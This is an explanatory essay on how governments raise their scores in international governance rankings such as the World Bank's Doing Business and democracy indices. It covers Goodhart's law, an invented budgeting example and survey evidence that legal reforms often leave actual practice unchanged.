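# How Governments Game International Governance Rankings, from Doing Business to Democracy Indices

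## What governance rankings measure and what counts as gaming them

A governance ranking is a list of countries ordered by their scores for some quality of their laws, institutions or government, such as how quickly a firm can register, how freely citizens vote or how often officials take bribes. Compilers, the organisations that produce these rankings, range from the World Bank to university institutes and the research arms of publishers. André Broome, a political economist at the University of Warwick, counts more than 250 global benchmarks that compilers have introduced since 2000. Donors, investors and voters read the results, so a government gains from a better score. It can get one by governing better or by targeting the score directly.

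An indicator is one measured item, such as the number of days needed to register a company. An index combines several indicators into a single score.

Seven rankings supply most of the evidence on gaming. The World Bank first published its Doing Business report in 2003 and began ranking countries in it in 2005, eventually covering 190. The report scored countries on how few, cheap and simple their rules were for a private firm. The Bank ended it in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US agency that makes large grants to poorer countries, publishes a yearly scorecard and uses it to help decide which countries are eligible. Under MCC's (2025) rules for fiscal year 2026, a country must pass 11 of 22 indicators, including Personal Freedom and at least one of Control of Corruption and Government Accountability.

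Three of the seven rate democracy. Freedom House (2026), an American non-governmental organisation, scores 195 countries and 13 territories on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, and labels each Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden scores 179 countries on several scales from 0 to 1. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research business in the same group as *The Economist*, gives 167 countries and territories a mark out of ten. It bases the mark on 60 indicators and sorts countries into four types, from full democracy to authoritarian regime (Congressional Research Service, *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean*, 2025).

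The last two combine data from other sources. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators merge dozens of outside surveys and ratings into six scores. Three of them rate control of corruption, the rule of law and political stability. The other three rate how effective the government is, how good its regulation is, and how freely citizens can choose and criticise their rulers, which the Bank calls voice and accountability. Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index similarly merges outside sources into one score for how corrupt experts and businesspeople believe a country's public sector to be.

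### From raw material to rank

Some indicators are de jure, meaning they are based on written law. The compiler reads statutes and regulations and records what they require or permit. MCC's indicator on women in the economy, for example, records whether the law lets a woman open a bank account, register a business or choose where to live. Legal indicators are cheap to collect and easy to check, but they don't measure whether people such as bank clerks obey the law.

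Other indicators come from counts and factual surveys. The MCC scorecard uses child mortality, inflation, the number of bank branches and cash machines per 100,000 adults, and the share of girls who finish school. These describe de facto conditions, meaning those that exist in practice, to the extent that the national statistics office records them honestly.

The rest of the data comes from expert coders, specialists who answer set questions about a country for an index. Freedom House used 134 analysts and 28 advisers for its 2026 edition, and it puts more weight on how rights work in practice than on legal guarantees. V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate each indicator for each country, so that no one person's view decides a score. Its *Democracy Report 2026* puts the total number of scholars and other experts involved at over 4,200. Researchers call a measure perception-based when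 it rests on the judgements of experts, businesspeople or citizens rather than on counts or legal texts. A survey can produce either kind of measure, since "Do you have a bank account?" yields a count and "How corrupt are your officials?" yields a perception.

Combining the indicators takes a string of decisions that few readers of the final list ever see. Freedom House awards 0 to 4 points per question, to a maximum of 40 for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and a conversion table turns the two totals into a label. The table has edges. In the 2022 edition India received 33 points on each half, which made it Partly Free; on the table then in use, two more civil liberties points would have made it Free. Sanyal and Arora (2022), in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*, reproduce both the scores and the table. (Sanjeev Sanyal was a member, and Aakanksha Arora deputy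 director, of the Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister, so they write as an interested party.)

A rank loses more information than a label does. V-Dem's best estimate for the United States on its Liberal Democracy Index for 2025 is 0.57, with a plausible range of 0.51 to 0.62. That estimate put the country 51st, but the rank doesn't show the range. Ranks are also relative, so a country can fall ten places in a year when nothing in it has changed. Similarly, a country passes most indicators on the MCC scorecard by beating the median of its income group, so roughly half the group fails however well everybody governs.

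A change in a country's rank is weak evidence of anything by itself. Broome finds that over the fifteen years of Doing Business rankings, the best and worst positions of 111 countries were more than 40 places apart, and those of 35 countries were 75 or more apart. He attributes this to the World Bank's repeated changes of method (in 2015 it altered nine of the ten indicator categories), changes in the regulations themselves, and coordinated efforts by many governments to climb. Only the coordinated efforts could be gaming, and some of them were not.

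### Why governments care

Aid is the most direct reason. A poor country has to pass the MCC scorecard to qualify for grants that Devex reports are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Rating agencies also consider how well a country is run when they grade its government's debt. Sanyal and Arora estimate that the Worldwide Governance Indicators make up roughly 18 to 20 percent of these sovereign ratings, and report that Moody's uses three of the six scores and Fitch all six. The indicators draw in turn on Freedom House, the EIU and V-Dem. If these estimates are right, the scores that political scientists give a country for press freedom have a small effect on its government's borrowing costs.

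The best evidence on how rankings affect investors and voters comes from experiments. *The Power of Ranking* (Kelley, Simmons and Doshi, 2016) reports survey experiments in which experienced investors were much more likely to recommend a country with a high Doing Business rank than one with a low rank. For a middle-ranked country, seeing the rank encouraged investment more than seeing the raw figures did. The investors were answering a questionnaire with no money at stake, but the results support ministers' evident belief that rankings influence investment. The same researchers tested Indian citizens and found signs that the ranking stirred competitive feelings.

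Governments also seek high rankings for prestige. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced that he wanted his country in the Doing Business top ten by 2010. Russia's presidential decrees of 2012 called for the country to rise from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Kelley and colleagues found 51 stories in the English-language press in 2016, covering 26 countries, that cited senior officials on the ranking. Heads of state made up 14 percent of those officials, and ministers or their deputies another 47 percent. For half of the countries, they found a public commitment to a particular rank. Such targets don't specify what has to change at home to reach them.

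### A definition of gaming

A government games a ranking when it raises its score in ways that leave the condition the score is meant to measure unchanged, or improve it much less than the higher score would lead a reader to expect.

The definition has three requirements. First, the government must have acted, so a country that rises because the compiler changed its method has not gamed the ranking. Second, the score must be higher than it would otherwise have been, which includes cases where a government keeps a score from falling. Third, the condition the score is meant to measure must lag behind the score. The definition leaves out motive, for reasons that the hard cases below make clearer.

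Real reform is the easy contrast. Citizens or firms notice the change, and the score goes up because of it.

Narrow reform is harder to classify. A government makes a real improvement to one item that the index measures and leaves everything around it alone. Registering a company now takes three days instead of thirty, while getting a building permit or enforcing a contract is as hard as before. If registration is one of ten indicators and the score rises by the corresponding amount, the score is about right and nobody has gamed it. But an index is a sample. Its makers choose a few items to represent a whole area of government, and readers assume that the unmeasured items change roughly in line with the measured ones. If a government fixes all ten measured items and nothing else, that assumption fails, and the same kind of reform becomes gaming. The difference is one of degree, and judging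 it fairly requires evidence about what the index leaves out.

Honest objection to a flawed method differs from both reform and gaming. Indices contain mistakes, and a government that points one out may raise its own score without changing anything at home. If the old score was too low, the correction brings it closer to actual conditions, whereas gaming moves it further away.

### Goodhart's law

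The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular in 1997. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." More cautiously, a measure tends to stop being a good one when rewards depend on its value.

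How badly it fails varies, and Majka and El-Mhamdi work out some of the cases. They write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and ask what happens to G when M is extremely high. If the goal and discrepancy are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected goal, counted from the average, approaches a fixed fraction of the measure, equal to the variance of the goal divided by the sum of the two variances. If the discrepancy has a quarter of the goal's variance, the goal is expected to account for four fifths of an outstanding score's distance above the average. In this outcome, which they call benign, the measure gradually becomes worse at telling the top cases apart, but picking a higher score still means picking a better case.

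They also construct a case where the discrepancy between the measure and the goal has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are not that rare, and the largest errors occur where the goal's value is lowest. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. If the worst-governed countries have the most inflated scores, the top of a ranking is the wrong place to look for good government.

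Some overstatement at the top of a ranking is ordinary measurement error, which occurs even when every government behaves. Gaming is the overstatement beyond that. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that they leave out players who act against the measure, as governments sometimes do. An earlier taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, summarised in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), includes them. It separates adversarial failure, where somebody deliberately exploits the measure, from three other kinds, of which causal failure matters most here. Good laws and good practice often go together because a capable state produces both, but passing the law does not make a state capable.

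### An invented example

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) supplied the economic logic behind this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which models an agent who does several tasks for someone else, the principal, who can measure some of the tasks well and others badly or not at all. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, rewarding one pulls effort away from the rest. Their recurring example is a teacher paid by test results, who drills basic skills and neglects curiosity and writing.

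With two tasks, of which only the first is measurable, they show that the best reward for the first rises and falls with this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the principal. C₁₂ is how much more difficult effort on one task makes effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. The more difficult each task makes the other, the weaker the reward for measured performance should be, and if the second term exceeds the first, the principal should penalise that performance. Their first proposition is that the best contract pays a flat wage when the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. They also mention outright cheating by a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test.

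An invented country and index show the same logic at work on a ranking. The index covers public access to government documents and runs from 0 to 100. Half of the score measures law, meaning whether a statute gives citizens the right to see documents, with deadlines and appeals. The other half measures practice, meaning how often people get the documents they ask for. The index is meant to represent practice, which is what its readers care about. The country starts at 40 out of 100 on each half, so its overall score is 40.

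The government has 60 million to spend. Raising its law score by one point costs 1 million, for drafting and parliamentary bargaining. Raising its practice score by one point costs 5 million, for archivists, training and offices outside the capital. Law and practice each make up half of the total score, so a million spent on law raises the total by 0.5 points, while a million spent on practice raises it by 0.1.

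| Where the 60 million goes | Law | Practice | Score | Score minus practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on law | 100 | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Half on each | 70 | 46 | 58 | +12 |
| All on practice | 40 | 52 | 46 | −6 |

A government that wants the highest score spends all its money on law rather than practice. Its score rises from 40 to 70, but its citizens get no more documents than before. A government that spends all its money on practice helps its citizens most but scores 24 points lower.

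A government can get this result without being cynical. Suppose that ministers value a point of practice for its own sake, as well as for what it adds to the score. At these prices, they will still spend the whole budget on the statute unless they value a point of practice in itself more than twice as much as a point of score.

The compiler can make practice the better investment by changing the weights, but only if law counts for less than one sixth of the score. Time also helps a little, because once law reaches 100, the government can gain nothing more there and spends its next 60 million on practice. That raises practice to 52 and the overall score to 76. This holds only if the compiler adds no new legal items for the government to satisfy.

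The example makes the index look better than a real one would, because it assumes the compiler can observe practice directly. A real compiler would need an indicator, such as the share of requests that get a reply within twenty days, and a ministry can meet that deadline by refusing requests.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal sets the reward and can decide to pay none. No one sets the reward for a rank, because donors, lenders, investors and newspapers each respond in their own way. The compiler controls little beyond what it measures, how it weights the items, and whether it publishes a rank at all.

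### Two hard cases

A reform can be real even if a government adopts it only because an index scores it. In 2016 Indonesia's minister for land and spatial planning said that his ministry had issued a regulation in response to the World Bank's Doing Business survey. Under the definition used here, his motive does not determine whether this was gaming. The reform was real if landowners could register property faster afterwards, and it was gaming if the regulation was never put into practice, even if he sincerely believed in it. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, but they can ask landowners how long registration takes.

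A government may pass over a more useful reform that no index scores, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about attention. People may object that this definition doesn't count that as gaming. The neglect is a real drawback of having the ranking, perhaps a large one, but the score is still accurate about what it covers. If "gaming" included such cases, the word would no longer distinguish the cases where the score misleads.

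In the opposite case, a government has selfish reasons for making a justified complaint. Sanyal and Arora wrote after several of India's democracy scores had fallen, and they want the Indian government to ask the World Bank to demand transparency and accountability from the organisations behind those scores. Some of what they say is worth checking, whatever their motives. The EIU's method calls for opinion polls on certain questions and lets experts answer where no poll exists. The latest such poll for India dated from 2012, so by their account India's score had rested on expert opinion alone ever since.

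Some of their other arguments are weaker. They call it arbitrary that Freedom House rated India Partly Free both in the mid-1970s, when the government suspended elections and censored the press, and in 1991–96, which they describe as years of economic liberalisation. But Freedom House was scoring political rights and civil liberties, so economic liberalisation does not show that the rating was arbitrary.

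A complaint to a ranking's compiler is gaming if it gets a score raised without making it more accurate, even if every official involved felt wronged. If the compiler responds by fixing a fault, so that the score matches actual conditions more closely, the complaint is not gaming, even if the complainant cared only about the rank. One practical sign that a complaint is not gaming is that the complainant wants the same correction for all countries, including where it would lower the complainant's own score.

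### Where a score can be influenced

A government that wants a better score without governing better can apply pressure at four stages of the process that produces the score.

A government can start by changing the rules that the index measures, as in the invented example. It can amend the statute, create the agency or cut the number of official steps. These changes are open, legal and often cheap.

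The witnesses come next. They are the people whose accounts of a country feed its score, including businesspeople who answer surveys, expert coders, and election observers. Freedom House asks separately about the elections of the head of government and the legislature, and for each it tells analysts to consider whether reputable observers judged the latest election to have met democratic standards. A third question, on whether elected leaders set policy, usually scores no higher than the average of those two. Three questions worth 12 of the 40 political rights points therefore depend partly on what observers report.

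The organisation that compiles a ranking can also be open to influence. Its staff make judgement calls, its managers have budgets, and the countries it scores may also be its members or clients. World Bank staff raised concerns in June 2020 about the Doing Business figures for Azerbaijan, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and an outside inquiry criticised the Bank for selling advice to governments it was also ranking.

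Finally, a government can try to weaken public trust in the index. This raises no score, so it falls just outside the definition of gaming, but it serves the same purpose because a low rank does little harm if nobody believes it. Sanyal and Arora propose a version that may also do some good. They want independent Indian think-tanks to build their own indices so that readers can compare them with the foreign ones.

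## Reforming to climb the Doing Business ranking

Governments that wanted a better Doing Business score mostly pursued it openly, by changing their own rules. Thousands of these changes are on record. Some helped firms and others did little except raise the score, and they are hard to tell apart without knowing how the World Bank calculated it.

### An imaginary firm and ten topics

World Bank staff invented a firm and asked how each country's rules would treat it, because real firms differ too much between countries to compare directly. According to the Bank's *Data notes* for the 2020 edition, the firm registering is a limited liability company in the country's largest business city. It has five owners, between 10 and 50 employees, rented premises of 929 square metres and a company deed ten pages long. The owners are healthy adults without criminal records. They know every requirement in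 advance, complete each step without delay and pay no bribes.

The staff then sent questionnaires about this firm, and about similar standard cases for other topics, to more than 15,000 local specialists. Most were lawyers, accountants, consultants and others who handle such paperwork for a living, though some were government officials. Where their estimates of time differed, the staff took the median. They didn't treat this as a statistical survey, since they were asking what the rules required and could check many answers against the legal texts. The method was cheap, but across the topics, about 14 percent of countries had only one or two respondents. Governments could also challenge the data, and they sent in 121 queries while the Bank was preparing the 2020 edition.

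The answers fed ten topics: starting a business, construction permits, electricity connections, registering property, credit, protection of minority investors, taxes, cross-border trade, enforcing contracts and insolvency. Between them the topics contained 41 indicators. The staff converted each one to a common scale with the same formula:

score = 100 × (worst value − country's value) / (worst value − best value)

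The World Bank's *Doing Business 2019* lists the best and worst values used to score each indicator. For the time needed to start a business, the best was half a day, in New Zealand, and the worst was 100 days. The worst value was the 95th percentile rather than the slowest country's time, which kept a few extreme cases from stretching the scale. The indicators within a topic counted equally, and so did the ten topics, with two small exceptions. The two credit indicators counted 60 and 40 percent, and the score for the tax rate was adjusted to reduce the penalty for moderate taxes.

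If a country cuts the time to start a business from 30 days to 10, its score on that indicator rises from 100 × (100 − 30) / 99.5 = 70.4 to 100 × (100 − 10) / 99.5 = 90.5, a gain of about 20 points. Time is one of four indicators in its topic, so the topic score rises by about 5 points. The topic is one of ten, so the overall score rises by about half a point.

Half a point could move a country several places in the crowded middle of the table. In the final ranking, published in the World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* (2020), Indonesia stood 73rd with 69.6 points. Another half point would have moved it past Luxembourg, Jamaica, Vietnam, Uzbekistan and Oman to 68th or better. The same gain would not have changed the rank of Eritrea, which was second from the bottom with 21.6.

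The formula also made it much easier to gain points from some reforms than from others. Many countries once required founders to deposit a minimum sum before registering a business, and the indicator gave its lowest score to a requirement of 400 percent of average annual income per person. A country that required 200 percent and abolished the rule gained 50 points on the indicator and 1.25 overall. That was more than twice the gain from cutting the wait to register by 20 days, and it took one change in the law. A country that cut the wait from 700 days to 100 would have gained nothing on the waiting-time indicator, though the reform would have helped entrepreneurs.

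The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviewed Doing Business at the request of the Bank's board. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* (2022), its report, found that 62.5 percent of the score rewarded less time, lower cost, or fewer steps or documents. Another 25.6 percent depended on whether a legal or institutional feature existed, and only 11.9 percent measured results observable in practice.

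### How governments organised to climb

Within a year of the first full ranking, leaders from countries including Algeria, Burkina Faso, Malawi and Mali had asked the Bank how to improve their ranking, not how to improve their regulations. Many governments then set up a body to work on their ranking. Kelley and colleagues list 51 countries that by 2015 had a reform committee using the Doing Business data. Shmulyan (2021), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, gives a later count of over seventy committees and 3,847 related reforms. The evaluators counted 2,960 reforms because they included only positive national reforms in the 2010 to 2020 editions.

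Not all of the reform committees were created because of the ranking. South Korea's dates from 1998, before the ranking existed, and World Bank staff found working reform committees in 80 of the 100 economies they examined. Some governments would have cut red tape without the ranking.

Public targets are better evidence of what governments were after, because a target rank has no meaning apart from the ranking.

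| Country | Rank when the campaign began | Target | Rank in the 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 100 | Top 20 within two years | 7 |
| Russia | 120 | 50 by 2015, 20 by 2018 | 28 |
| Morocco | 128 (2010 edition) | Top 50 | 53 |
| India | 130 | 50, later 30 | 63 |
| Indonesia | 109 | 40 | 73 |

Only Georgia finished within its target, but all five countries climbed at least 36 places. Some of that movement may come from the Bank's changes in method, which Broome found shifted many countries' rankings substantially. But five governments that had all announced they aimed to climb are unlikely to have risen this far by chance.

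Rwanda had the most elaborate system for reform. A dedicated unit in the Rwanda Development Board wrote an annual action plan, a steering committee supervised the work at cabinet level, and a parliamentary committee could fast-track the laws. The Bank credited Rwanda with more reforms than any other country over the decade, and Rwanda rose from 67th in the 2010 edition to 38th in the last. Georgia climbed further. By the 2019 edition, starting a company there took a single procedure and registering property took one day. Some critics accuse Georgia of gaming the system, but a sincere reformer would also introduce one-step registration, so the score alone can't show whether they are right.

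The Bank's own staff wrote "reform memorandums" telling governments which changes to laws and procedures would raise their country's score. Eight of the ten countries that the evaluators studied closely had received one. The evaluators found useful advice in the memorandums but noted that the recommendations rarely drew on other sources, so they could miss a country's larger problems. The process could be quick. In February 2008 the Albanian government asked the Bank's reform unit to review a draft law protecting investors, and a month later it enacted the law unanimously.

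### Whether the ranking speeded reform

A long list of reforms doesn't show that the ranking caused them. Kelley and colleagues tested for an effect by checking whether four measures of starting a business (procedures, days, cost and minimum capital) each fell faster in 134 countries after the first full ranking appeared, which they date to 2006. Their regressions controlled for the previous year's value, national income, growth, regime type, World Bank loans and fixed differences between countries.

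All four measures were lower after 2006 than before, but they had already been falling. Once the researchers controlled for a steady yearly trend, only two still showed a break. The number of procedures was about 2 percent lower than the trend would predict and costs were about 5 percent lower, with both results borderline statistically significant. The number of days, perhaps the figure ministers most liked to quote, no longer showed a break distinguishable from noise.

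The researchers call the effects modest and point out that the test was hard to pass because the Bank had phased in its publicity. It had put data online from 2002 and published lists of the best and worst performers before it ranked everyone. That is a fair defence, but a deeper problem is that the full ranking covered every country at once. This left no unranked group for comparison, so the data cannot separate the ranking's effect from anything else that encouraged deregulation around 2006. The measures are also the Bank's own, so the test can detect faster changes in the recorded rules but not whether firms got through the procedures any faster.

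Their comparison of countries with and without committees is more suggestive. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with committees made 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 for the others. They rose 11 places on average while the others fell 13, though some of that fall came from being overtaken. They also gained more places per reform, about 1.03 against 0.55. The researchers read this as a sign that committees chose reforms with the ranking in mind. That seems right to me, but the larger gain per reform might also reflect the size of the reforms, since a well-organised government might carry out bigger ones. Governments that badly wanted to climb were presumably also the ones that set up committees, so the committees may not have caused the difference.

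The researchers also looked for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it. They did not study the quality of the reforms.

### What investors made of a rank

The experiment by Kelley and colleagues, in which investors favoured highly ranked countries, involved 150 investment professionals in the United States, all with more than five years in the industry. They all read about an unnamed emerging economy with the same four figures, taken from India: 7 percent growth, 6 percent inflation, 10 percent unemployment and income of $6,000 a head. One group saw only these figures. A second group also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, which was India's target, and a third that it ranked 130th, which was India's actual position.

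Investors who saw a rank of 30th scored 1.13 points higher than those who saw 130th on a seven-point scale of willingness to recommend an investment. Most of the gap came from the poor rank. Compared with investors who saw no rank, those who saw 130th scored about one point lower, while those who saw 30th scored only 0.15 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a government benefits from escaping a poor rank but gains little from reaching a very good one.

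Random assignment makes this the cleanest of the study's three parts, because only the rank differed between the groups. It is also the most artificial, since real investors know which country they are looking at and have far more information than four figures. The researchers say the experiment doesn't prove that a high rank brings in money.

One case study of India relies entirely on sources outside the World Bank. While campaigning for prime minister, Narendra Modi attacked the governing party over India's rank. After he took office in 2014, his government published 46 reform proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost item by item, and it later cut the time to register a business from 27 days to 1. It also copied the Bank's method by scoring India's states on a 98-point plan. Before a state election, his finance minister attacked Bihar's chief minister over the state's 21st place.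 When India climbed thirty places into the top hundred, the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said the government should ask Indians whether business had become easier.

The case shows the mechanism at work in a way regressions can't, but it doesn't measure how much the ranking added. The researchers think Modi would have been a reformer anyway. The index mainly gave him a list of things to reform.

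### The case that the competition did good

The best argument for Doing Business is that the Bank was pushing governments towards reforms that work. The Bank's evaluators tested this with a structured review of research on the ten topics. They began with 9,221 studies and kept the 103 that met strict rules about method, such as dealing with selection bias by design. Of these, 85 percent linked the reforms to some economic or development benefit.

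Reforms mostly bring benefits in the area they target. Cheaper registration encourages firms to start up or leave the informal economy. Smoother customs procedures are associated with more trade, and simpler tax administration with better compliance. Better credit records and broader rules on collateral are generally associated with more lending to private firms, though the evidence is mixed. The evaluators found no rigorous evidence of benefits for two of the ten topics, electricity and construction permits. Russia rose from 182nd to 26th on construction permits in ten years.

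The 85 percent is a share of studies, so it doesn't measure how large the benefits were, and it may be inflated because journals tend to favour positive results. Many of the studies also defined a reform differently from Doing Business. For instance, there is good evidence that an easier court system helps investment, but not that the particular court practices the Bank scored do. And a study of a well-run customs reform can't show what happens when a ministry rushes one through before the Bank's yearly deadline.

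The evaluators also argue that a poor rank often got a government to discuss regulation with the Bank for the first time, and that the bodies it then created sometimes moved on to problems no indicator covered. Morocco's committee took on new subjects and extended its work to the regions, and Russia and India had their provinces or states compete with one another. But in Afghanistan the agenda never went beyond the Bank's list.

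The evaluators' country studies are much less encouraging. Morocco climbed 75 places while growth and job creation slowed, and a Bank specialist there saw no connection between the rank and the daily life of firms. Indian business groups and foreign investors said they hadn't felt the benefits, and some complained that the reforms left out land, labour and bureaucracy. The evaluators also found that several scores poorly matched what firms themselves reported. The indicators missed some real progress too. Of 38 country strategies that included work on Doing Business topics, 74 percent wholly or mostly met their reform objectives, but only 45 percent also showed better indicators.

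### Growth

World Bank reports had repeatedly linked better scores to jobs and growth. The Bank's evaluators collected 89 claims of this kind from eleven editions of Doing Business and found that only 13 percent of the articles cited in support used robust methods. In the evaluators' own regressions, many of the links between scores and growth, employment or foreign investment disappeared when they added control variables. The results varied so much with small changes to the regressions that the evaluators declined to present them as findings.

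A 2023 study in the *Journal of Comparative Economics* compared changes in countries' Doing Business scores with changes in real GDP per person and, as African Business reports, found no consistent positive effect. Higher scores were associated with lower GDP in the short run, and the pattern held across different specifications and sources of GDP data. The study suggests that chasing the score may have drawn attention away from more substantial reforms. It also raises the possibility of gaming and notes that Rwanda ranked 38th, ahead of the Netherlands at 42nd.

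This is good evidence against treating a rising score as a forecast of growth, but weaker evidence that the reforms did harm. A government may start a campaign to improve its score because its economy is already in trouble, so a better score can coincide with a weak economy without having caused it. Shmulyan points out that fewer Russian businesses opened, and more failed, while the country was climbing the ranking. But Western sanctions and falling oil revenue put Russia into recession in 2015, during the climb, and no registration reform could have offset that.

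The growth study and the 103 studies can both be right. A reform may bring in more registered firms or speed up exports but have too small an effect to show up in national income, especially if other problems are holding the economy back. Russia also fits this pattern, if its electricity connections really did get faster. Two of its largest gains were on electricity connections and cross-border trade, yet in a 2012 survey only 2 percent of Russian businesspeople named electricity as their biggest obstacle and 3 percent named trade. Corruption, workforce skills and political instability were consistently among the top five obstacles, and the ranking covered none of them.

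Evidence from firms can separate that kind of reform from gaming, but GDP figures can't, because both leave growth roughly where it was. Rwanda rose to fourth in the world on credit after seven recorded reforms. In a 2019 survey, 12 percent of Rwandan firms said they had bank financing for investment, and more firms named access to finance as their main constraint than named any other. One survey can't show whether lending had grown since the reforms began, but 12 percent is much lower than a reader would expect from a country ranked fourth.

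## Paper reforms: laws that change while practice does not

Rwanda ranks far higher on credit than its firms' actual borrowing would suggest. This raises the suspicion of a paper reform, a change in written rules that has little or no effect on practice.

Reforms stay on paper for different reasons. Some laws never take effect because, after parliament passes them, no minister signs the order to start them, no ministry writes the detailed regulations, or the treasury does not fund the new agency. This failure is fairly easy to catch, because anyone can check whether the order or the budget line exists.

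Other laws are in force, but officials often ignore them. Uganda has had an Access to Information Act since 2005, but between 2018 and 2025 only 25 percent of information requests got any response, and 14 percent of applicants obtained what they had asked for, according to *East Africa's accountability problem* (Akankwatsa 2026).

The hardest case to spot is a law that binds most people but not the well connected, who get round it by private arrangement. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019), in *Doing business in a deals world*, call such an arrangement a deal. A firm's treatment then depends partly, perhaps very little, on the formal rules and partly on whom its owner knows or bribes, or which fixer he hires. They cite research on Tunisia under President Ben Ali, where firms connected to him made higher profits, especially in heavily regulated sectors.

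Deals can even shape the written law. In *Deals versus Rules*, Pritchett recalls finding that officials had split plastic cards into two items in Argentina's tariff schedule. Cards with electronic coding could enter freely, while plain ones still needed an import licence. He inferred that an importer had sought the new category to avoid a fight with domestic card makers.

### Legal days and reported days

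*How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, by the development economists Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), is the main test of how far law and practice diverge. It compares the World Bank's Doing Business data, which recorded how many days the law required for a procedure, with the Bank's Enterprise Surveys, which asked managers how many days the procedure had taken them. Three procedures appear in both datasets in broadly comparable form: getting an operating licence, getting a construction permit and bringing in imports. The surveys cover 150 to 360 firms in smaller economies and 1,200 to 1,800 in larger ones, according to a summary of the article by LIRNEasia, an Asian think tank (*How Business is Done in the Developing World*, 2015).

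Firms in the same country, under the same law, reported very different waits. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010), an earlier version of the study, covers more than 100 countries and gives Ecuador as an example. Doing Business put the time to start a business there at 65 days. Of the 265 firms that reported getting an operating licence, the fastest tenth had it within a day, and the slowest tenth waited 60 days or more.

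Most firms also waited much less time than the law implied. In the 2010 version, the median legal time for a construction permit was 210 days, while firms reported an average of 59. In the 2015 article, the median was 177 days by law and 30 in the surveys. Kar and colleagues report that in India in 2014, the legal time was about 180 days and the average reported time was 33, with answers ranging from one day to 365.

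Longer legal times were also a weak predictor of longer waits. The legal time for a construction permit ranged from 77 to 601 days across countries. If every firm followed the rules, waits would rise by the same 524 days over that range. The predicted wait rose by only 2.7 days for a favoured firm, at the 25th percentile of waits in its country, and by 130 days for a disfavoured firm, at the 90th percentile. All of that 130-day increase came at the lower end of the range, so beyond some point a longer legal time didn't predict a longer wait even for disfavoured firms. A government could therefore cut a very long legal time and gain points in a ranking that counted legal days, while leaving nearly every firm's wait unchanged.

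Some countries had more than one Enterprise Survey, so the economists could check whether firms waited less after the legal time fell. They found little association, as a cut in legal days was as likely to come with longer reported waits as with shorter ones.

### How far to trust the comparison

The two sources measure slightly different things. The World Bank's *Dealing with Construction Permits methodology* describes how Doing Business split the building of a warehouse into separate procedures and collected a time for each. The firm survey asks a single question, worded in the World Bank's *Enterprise Survey 2014-2016, Panel Data* (2017) for Myanmar as the number of days taken to get a construction-related permit. A manager might count only one approval out of a dozen. Some managers might also be thinking of a shop extension rather than a warehouse, which would explain some of the variation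 between firms. The question leaves out anyone who gave up or built without applying for a permit. In the Myanmar data, only 101 of 1,239 records hold a usable answer.

These problems make the size of the gap between legal and reported days fairly weak evidence. They do less to undermine the finding that the two are barely correlated. If managers everywhere counted only one step in ten, the waits they reported would be too short, though they should still be longer in countries with slower laws. Careless answers would weaken that relationship, perhaps a lot, but it's harder to see how they would almost erase it for fast firms while leaving it clear for slow ones.

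Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett conclude that where regulation is strict and the state is too weak to enforce it, the written rules mostly create room for firms and officials to make deals. Pritchett compares the law to outdoor temperature. An average January day reaches 25°F in Minneapolis and 68°F in Phoenix, but a survey of the temperature people were experiencing would find much the same average in both cities, because most people in Minneapolis would be indoors. Deals shelter firms from the law in a similar way, but the law still matters a great deal to firms that cannot get one.

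Paying a bribe doesn't always get a firm faster service. Firms that faced demands for bribes waited about 1.5 times as long for a construction permit, an operating licence or an electricity connection as firms that didn't have to pay, according to conference highlights published by the World Bank. Officials may be demanding bribes from firms without connections, while favoured firms get their permits in a day, perhaps without being asked for anything.

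Kar and colleagues tested how the strength of the state affects the link between rules and practice, using 136 surveys with at least 30 responding firms each. They measured the share of firms that got approval in under 15 days, which they treat as a sign that nobody applied the rules properly. Approvals were mostly quick in both Sudan and Malaysia, presumably for opposite reasons. Stricter rules went with fewer quick approvals in capable states, as one would expect, but with more in very weak states. Pritchett's explanation is that a tougher law pushes firms at the margin to stop complying and start buying influence.

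This comparison is across countries, so it can't prove that loosening a rule would bring firms back into compliance. If it would, Doing Business looks somewhat better than the 2015 article implies. Simplifying the law in a weak state could lead more firms to go through the official process, and the waits they report might then get longer. This may have happened in some of the countries where legal days fell and reported days rose, but the survey averages can't separate those cases from paper reforms.

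### Scoring law and practice apart

The compilers of an index can look for paper reform by asking separate questions about law and practice. Global Integrity, a non-profit organisation that studies corruption, did this in its country scorecards and from 2007 published the difference between the two as an "implementation gap". For example, it asked whether the law let citizens form anti-corruption groups, and separately whether such groups could operate in practice and whether the state had jailed any activists.

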